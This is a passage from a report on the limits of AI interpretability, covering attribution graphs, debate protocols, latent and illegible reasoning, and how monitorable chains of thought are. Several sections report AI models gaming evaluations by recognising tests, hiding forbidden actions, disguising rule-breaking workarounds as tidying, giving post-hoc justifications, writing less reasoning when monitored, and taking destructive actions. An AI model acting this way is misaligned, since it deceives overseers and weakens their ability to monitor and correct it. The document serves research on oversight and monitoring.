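Errors accumulate fastest in a chain, where each step depends on the one before. For a single token, the chain can't be very long. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, and 62 steps that are each 99% likely to be right will all be right 54% of the time. The important paths are often much shorter. In one comparison, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 links in a graph made with their cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 in one made with a separate transcoder for each layer. But when a model writes a thousand tokens of reasoning and reads them back, each new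 token can depend on all the earlier ones, so the longest possible chain is about a thousand times as long. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well people could explain one token, but a more plausible one for a long piece of work.

Errors do accumulate in current tools. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations in a model and in the simplified copy that their graphs describe, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). Over further layers, the directions gradually diverged, while the sizes of the effects could become badly wrong.

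### How much the attribution graphs explained

Lindsey and colleagues say that they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. A graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections after a program has removed the least important parts.

Researchers can remove more, but they pay for it. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared four versions of the same graph. The completeness score is roughly the share of the inputs to important nodes that the remaining features account for:

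| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could study 27 nodes in an afternoon, but would miss about two-fifths of what feeds into the important ones, even for one token of a made-up acronym.

Many of the failures come mainly from gaps in the tools, not from length. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It left out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed. In another test, a user disguised a request for malware by scrambling the letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, which stands for activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Better tools might fix both problems without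 making anything shorter, so the figure of a quarter mostly reflects the state of the tools in 2025. Ameisen and colleagues do list complexity as a separate limitation, and say that even a successful graph is hard to explain succinctly.

### Two laboratories change their aims

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing a complete account of how networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and others on the team, gives several reasons. One is that models now write long chains of reasoning, hold conversations over many turns and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms much more complex. The other reasons mostly concern methods. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools leave errors that show no sign of going away, and when a researcher switches off one part of a network, another can take over its work and hide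 what the first part did. The team doesn't rule out that complete explanations will become possible with more time, but regards the attempt as one bet among several.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but gives urgency as the main reason for the change. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and they can't wait for a theory of the whole network.

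Not everyone agrees with the change. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful to the network, and that a full understanding would make it much easier to work out what is going on. Also after DeepMind's decision, Tigges and colleagues found that many neurons have concise descriptions, though this is more about whether the parts are readable than how many there are.

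The two teams had spent years on the problem, so their decisions are good evidence that a complete explanation is impractical for now. They are weaker evidence that nobody will ever produce one, because a team that wants results within 18 months would drop a ten-year project even if it was sure to succeed.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can trust an argument that is too long to follow if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, because a program can check that every line follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. The program doesn't need to represent what the proof is about, and it doesn't become less accurate as the proof gets longer.

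In an extreme case from 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to solve a problem about colouring whole numbers red or blue. No three numbers of the same colour may satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. They proved that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Its steps are elementary, but reading them all would take something like 250,000 years. Programs can confirm that the result is true, but the proof gives a person no idea why the limit is 7,824 rather than some other number.

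AI systems can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, and when they write a proof in Lean, a computer can confirm the result before any mathematician understands it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using this ability, though they didn't deny that the models have it. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), calls solving problems a tool and a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, and mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof until, ideally, it fitted into a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of answers will crowd out this work.

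Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that some human proofs are already beyond any one person's understanding. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof that took decades and fills thousands of pages. Nguyen expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and doesn't think this is necessarily a defect.

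This precedent shows that a community can understand something that none of its members can hold in mind. It works because theorems connect the pieces of a proof, and a theorem is short and exact enough that a mathematician can rely on it thousands of times without having read its proof. Descriptions of neurons aren't that exact. "Responds to Texas" may be right for strong activations and wrong for weak ones, so researchers who relied on one another's descriptions would pass on errors as well as knowledge.

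A proof checker also needs a precise statement to check. Nobody knows how to write "this model never deceives its users" in Lean.

### Grouping steps together

The medallists' account of how proofs reach textbooks also suggests that people might deal with a long computation by looking for a shorter description of it. Temperature is such a description of the molecules in a flask of gas. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they group dozens of features as "Texas" and treat the group as one variable.

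Some grouping of features is unavoidable. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. The larger they made the transcoder, the more specialised its features became. A person who wants a variable for "about to say 'during'" therefore has to combine several features. Ameisen and colleagues say that doing this by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

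Simplifying a graph can hide how its parts affect one another. In a puzzle that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's partner, a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-link path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these features at the first layer, which made the graph far easier to read. But the longer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn, and the shorter one did not.

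Summaries can also omit exceptions. Autoencoders sometimes produce a feature for American cities that doesn't activate for New York or Los Angeles, because more specialised features activate instead. The label "US cities" would describe this feature well on average but be wrong about two of the cities that people mention most.

Researchers can test a group like any other variable, by swapping its value between runs. Good groups could greatly shorten an explanation, but a short description that keeps everything important may not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is in effect a conjecture that it does.

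### Letting AI systems do the reading

A computer can read 286,000 descriptions in far less than 33 days. An AI system could summarize them in batches of 50, then summarize those summaries in the same way. This would give about 5,700 summaries at the first level, 115 at the second, three at the third and a single page at the top. A person who doubted a sentence on that page could trace it to individual neurons by reading about 150 items, which would take 25 minutes at ten seconds each.

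The person would then be trusting the AI reader instead of their own reading. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into paragraphs of English, is the most developed example. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, its training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, although the explanations become more informative as training goes on. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that readers can't trace an explanation to the part of the activation that produced it, and that the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it is supposed to report. With an attribution graph, however long, a reader can at least inspect each link. Lindsey says that Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

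Spot checks help if errors are common. If only one of the 5,700 first-level summaries is misleading, someone who opens branches at random will almost certainly miss it. Finding it requires some idea of where to look.

A second AI system could look for the problem. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. One breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other attacks the weakest, and they continue until the judge can settle a single small point. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that in trials with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false.

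For example, suppose a 617-digit number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can prove that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because no number in the lower half of the possible divisors divides it, and none in the upper half does. One of these two claims must be false, but the opponent can't tell which. If the opponent guesses correctly, the debater splits that half in two and makes the same argument again, so the opponent would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to expose the lie. The judge could settle this case with the quick test, but there may be no such test for a claim about what a model will do next year.

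In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. The opponent only estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The first debater must then show that some estimate is too high or too low, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the error is either. They proved that an honest debater can win this way with about as much computation as a dishonest one, provided the honest argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps barely affect its conclusion.

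An argument that needs all of its 300 steps doesn't meet this condition. If each step drops from certain to 99% likely, and the errors are independent, the conclusion drops from certain to 5% likely. An argument with many separate lines of evidence can meet the condition. The new protocol is therefore most useful where errors accumulate least, and it doesn't solve the problem of long chains of reasoning. The theorem also assumes idealised debaters, and trained models may not debate well.

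### Explaining one thing at a time

People rarely need to know everything a model does. Someone with a specific question can ignore most of the neurons, just as a doctor can follow one patient's path through a decision tree with a million questions. About 200 neurons were enough for Llama to choose between singular and plural verbs, and a researcher could read their descriptions in 35 minutes.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example involving a more important question. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model was much better than earlier ones at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate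 rose to roughly 8%. This corrected a dangerously reassuring result, even though the researchers understood very little of what else was going on inside the model.

But somebody had to suspect that the model was recognising the tests. A narrow explanation answers only the question the researcher asked, about the cases they looked at. An attribution graph covers one prompt, and a different prompt with the same answer may involve other features. Although one clear example can show that a model sometimes cheats, no single explanation can show that it never does, so this limit matters most for claims that something never happens.

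Researchers can sample more cases. If they examine 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no deception, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. For a model that handles a billion conversations, that still allows up to about a million deceptive ones. The estimate also holds only if future conversations resemble the sample and the researchers would have recognised any deception in it. A model that deceives people only in rare circumstances could pass such a test, and finding those circumstances may require the general understanding that a narrow explanation leaves out.

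## Do stronger models reason in less human ways?

Explanations that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones. Leo Gao expects a model's best guess about the world to move further from human terms as the model becomes more capable. In 2019, Chris Olah predicted that networks would first become easier to understand and only later harder.

### Olah's curve

Olah then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger describes Olah's curve of how interpretable networks will be as they get stronger. It starts high with the simplest models, such as linear regression, where each input has one coefficient that anyone can read. The curve then falls, rises to a peak near human ability and falls again. Olah gave a reason for each turn, and each reason could turn out to be wrong:

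| Turn | Olah's reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| First fall | Weak networks lack the capacity for the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones | Small networks with clear concepts |
| Rise | Stronger networks can hold the full concepts | Networks that improve at a task while their concepts stay muddled |
| Second fall | The most useful concepts are now ones that people lack | Superhuman networks with concepts that people find no harder to learn |

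Olah's example of the rise was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, which has clearer concepts than AlexNet, from 2012. InceptionV1 makes less than half as many errors as AlexNet with only about a twelfth as many weights, so the comparison links clear concepts to ability or design, not size. Cammarata's image networks stayed legible across a 300-fold range of sizes. Even the smallest had broad concepts rather than confused ones, which counts against Olah's reason for the first fall.

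In the comments under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, someone asked where AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program, belonged on the curve. Olah could only speculate, but he thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected the second fall in interpretability to come from abstractions that are very useful once mastered but take more and more work to master. Hubinger's post calls these abstractions "alien", but they would count as unfamiliar in this report's terms, because people could still learn them. The grandmasters' partial success with AlphaZero's concepts fits this description. Hubinger suspected that the second fall appears only because the curve is drawn for an unaided human, and that interpretability might level off or keep rising for a person with AI help.

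Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the post about a year later, found the evidence for the curve weak. Nobody had worked out how image classifiers built their apparently human concepts, and a wide enough search for the image that most activates a neuron tends to produce something bizarre. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People understand their own concepts, yet neuroscientists can't recover them from the brain's wiring. So if interpretability fell in stronger models, poor tools could be the cause.

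It is also hard to place a language model on the curve. Language models surpassed people at predicting the next token years ago, when they were still much worse than people at planning and mathematics. A model could therefore be past the peak for some concepts and short of it for others.

### Larger models and human readers

One way to compare models of different sizes with people is to measure how long people take to read each word. People slow down at words they don't expect, and a language model's probabilities give a measure of how unexpected a word is, called its surprisal:

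surprisal = log₂(1 / *p*(word | text so far))

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. Reading time rises roughly in line with surprisal. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that in several families of open models, the larger versions predicted text better but reading times worse. The larger versions particularly underestimated how long people spend on names.

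A likely reason is that large models have learned more facts than most readers have. After "the capital of Burkina Faso is", a large model will give "Ouagadougou" a probability close to 1, while many readers will slow down at the word. In later work, Oh, Schuler and a colleague found that the mismatch was largest for rare words, which larger models learn to predict unusually well. They had also found that the match with readers peaked after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny amount by current standards.

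In 2025 Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues showed that the comparison had depended on using the models' last layers. When the researchers took next-word predictions from earlier layers, larger models matched people's reading times as well as smaller ones did, or better. So the larger models first form predictions that resemble a reader's expectations, then refine them with knowledge that most readers lack. This is some evidence against the idea that larger models process sentences in a less human way. It is weaker evidence that they use the same variables as people, since two systems can make identical predictions using different variables.

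Vision models have shown a similar change. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues found that this trend had reversed, and that the most accurate networks relied on different parts of the image from those the brain uses. Networks predicted neural activity better when the researchers also trained them to rely on the parts people find important. High accuracy therefore doesn't require a network to depart from the brain's method, though ordinary training may cause it to.

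Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared hundreds of vision networks in 2024 and found that, as the networks grew, their match with the brain levelled off rather than declined, while their match with people's behaviour kept improving. Even a decline would not make the networks impossible to understand. A network that identifies a dog by its ears may match the brain less well than one that uses the whole face, but people can easily understand how it identifies the dog. Cammarata's networks can therefore be easy to understand at every size, even if the larger ones resemble the brain less.

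### Reasoning that stops making sense

Most current models write a chain of thought before they answer a hard question. Developers improve this reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its answer is right. If the reward depends only on the answer, the reasoning doesn't have to stay in readable English. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero, trained this way, mixed languages in its reasoning. For its next model, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

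Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models later that year and found that reinforcement learning often made their reasoning hard for people and other models to follow. Claude models were the exception. Illegible reasoning was more common on harder questions, and it typically ended in a readable answer.

Jose's experiments gave mixed evidence on whether the strange text helps models answer correctly. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. But when a model attempted the same question several times, its more readable attempts were no more or less likely to be right. Perhaps the model needs some of the strange text but not any particular amount of it. Deleting text also leaves the model with fewer tokens, and it might use the extra tokens only to do more computation.

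A sharper test would replace each strange passage with meaningless filler of the same length, or with a plain-English version of what it seems to mean. If the model performed just as well with the filler, it wouldn't have needed any information in the words. If it performed as well only with the plain version, the passage would be shorthand. If it performed worse with both, the passage might contain something people can't read, although a bad translation would give the same result.

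Shorthand seems to be the better description of at least one recent model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that GPT-6 Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers could generally follow the reasoning, but it contained more phrases with no clear meaning. The institute expects that some of these phrases, though not all, would make sense to someone who knew the context, such as OpenAI's classification levels for cybersecurity. It also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to understand later in a long task.

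A model could also write ordinary-looking text that secretly carries other reasoning. To test this, OpenAI chose maths problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them covertly while doing a programming task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. This is good evidence that Astra can't yet hide long calculations in ordinary-looking text, at least when the monitor is looking for irrelevant maths.

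### Reasoning in activations

Some experimental models leave words out of their reasoning altogether. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model turns its final state *h* into a single token, and that token becomes the next input. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens to choose from, so each choice passes on at most 16 bits. In a design called Coconut, the model skips the choice and uses the state itself as the next input:

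*x*_(*t*+1) = *h*_*t*

In the smallest version of GPT-2, *h* is a list of 768 numbers, which can hold far more than one word. Researchers use the term latent reasoning for reasoning with *h* instead of words. Some had proposed that it lets a model explore many lines of thought at once, which would be very different from how people reason.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, using small versions of GPT-2 and Llama trained with Coconut and a related method called CODI. Each model had six latent steps per problem. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when all six were removed. The researchers also trained models that could answer with or without latent steps, so both modes learned from the same data. On the puzzles, the two modes' accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The earlier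 advantage of latent reasoning therefore probably came from the training, and a parallel search during the latent steps can't explain it.

The models did rely on their latent steps for school maths problems, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the reasoning in those steps. They compared each latent state with the model's vocabulary and listed the ten closest tokens. A program then worked backwards from the answer, checking whether the numbers needed for each expected step appeared at earlier positions. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The tokens closest to the latent states included 30, then 40, then 70.

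The program found a complete set of expected steps in up to 65–93% of the problems the models got right, depending on the model. It found them less often when the answer was wrong. Some matches may be luck, because ten tokens at each position give the program many numbers to choose from and school problems reuse small numbers. A second method makes luck less likely to explain most of the matches. It proposes a reasoning step without knowing the expected one, changes the problem, and checks whether the decoded tokens change as they should if that step is right. This method also found reasoning for most right answers and only a minority of wrong ones.

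Their training made these models likely to follow human steps. They learned from worked solutions, and Coconut's training replaces the written steps with latent ones a few at a time. A model that learned latent reasoning only from rewards for right answers might reason differently. The tested models were also weak. With Coconut, the small Llama model got 36% of the maths problems right, compared with 59% when it wrote out its reasoning.

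*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models, with up to eight billion weights, and found that a simple linear map could turn latent states into close approximations of the states a model has after writing the corresponding steps. The paper calls the latent states faithful encodings of the reasoning and says that the early ones are critical to the answer, but its interventions support this less well. Removing all the latent states changed only 10.7% of the answers. Copying the latent states from one problem into another changed 2.5%, whereas copying a written chain of thought changed 95%.

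Chang and colleagues changed up to 24% of the answers by shifting an early latent state in a direction chosen to favour the right answer. This shows that the states can influence the answer, but not what they normally contribute, because the shift was designed to have that effect. People can apparently read the latent reasoning in these models, but the models make little use of it.

### Half an hour of maths in one pass

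Ordinary models also reason without writing, since every token involves a pass through many layers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* asked models to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. It estimated each model's time horizon, the time a person typically needs for a question that the model gets right half the time. The people had a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks had no human times, so the researchers used another model's estimates. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of roughly three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019.

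GPT-6 Astra is far above this trend. On competition maths, the AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This jump from one model to the next is about three doublings, or three years of progress at the earlier rate. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer.

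Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra used a looped design, in which the same layers process a token several times before the model writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers' alarm at the news and OpenAI's reply that it had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

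Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that looping adds unwritten computation, as extra layers do, without suppressing written reasoning, though a model that computes more in each pass may then need to write less. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* similarly argues that a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. The main risk it raises is that a developer could later increase the number of loops with little effort.

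Even a factor of two could matter. The post cites a rough estimate that a model's time horizon without written reasoning doubles when it has 1.3 times as many layers. On that estimate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, though repeated layers probably help less than new ones. Published research doesn't show a steady move towards more loops. One model with 3.5 billion weights could run 64 loops, but the largest looped model in the literature the post surveys has 20 billion weights and uses two.

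### A less informative chain of thought

The loss of written reasoning already affects attempts to monitor models. OpenAI has a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answer a question about what Astra did, for instance whether a hint in the prompt influenced its answer. The score is

(share of real cases that the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases that it clears)

A monitor that gets 80% of the first and 90% of the second right scores 0.72, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

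In two tests, the gap remained even for longer chains. One was about destructive actions. The other asked health questions and added a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In a programming test, the gap remained only for short chains. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the monitor's threshold for calling reasoning suspicious, but Astra's wording also played a part. It often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while its predecessor more openly called it a way round the rules. Neither habit is alien, since people also give respectable reasons for conclusions they reached in other ways and use euphemisms for cheating.

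Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16% and GPT-5.5 under 2%. In one case, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, which was about the identity of an official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. OpenAI doesn't know why control has improved so much, but is fairly sure the model's design is not the reason.

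OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but says most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. In one exception, a simulated hacking task, OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks included none.

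### Unwritten reasoning in familiar terms

A model can reason without text and still use human variables, just as a person who adds 36 and 59 in their head still uses ordinary numbers. When Astra named the official while writing about a desk, it presumably recalled a fact that the other models stated openly, but didn't write it down.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 gives more direct evidence from inside a model. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The model also often recognises that it is being tested, but doesn't always write this down. "This is a test" and "this is forbidden" are both human concepts, and researchers could find them in the activations even if a monitor that read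 only the text missed them.

Models that write out less of their reasoning could still come to reason in less human ways. When a model has to reason in text, its habits stay close to how people write, at least at the start of reinforcement learning. Reasoning within a single pass isn't tied to human writing in this way, although the same layers also have to predict what people write. A half-hour maths problem can involve hundreds of small steps, and one pass may not have enough layers to do them in sequence. The model might do many of them in parallel, as in the method that merges swaps of cups in pairs. It might also recognise the right approach at once and skip the failed ideas that take up much of a person's half hour. Working in parallel would be an unfamiliar algorithm, while recognising the approach would resemble an expert's intuition, but neither requires variables that people lack.

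Time horizons can't distinguish between these possibilities because they measure only whether the answer is right. Researchers would have to look for the intermediate results inside the model, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did, on problems that take people one, five and thirty minutes. They could repeat this for several generations of models and intervene on what they found. If stronger models still solved the problems but the expected intermediate results gradually disappeared, that would be evidence of a less human method. To show that the variables were also unfamiliar, researchers would have to find out what had replaced the expected results.
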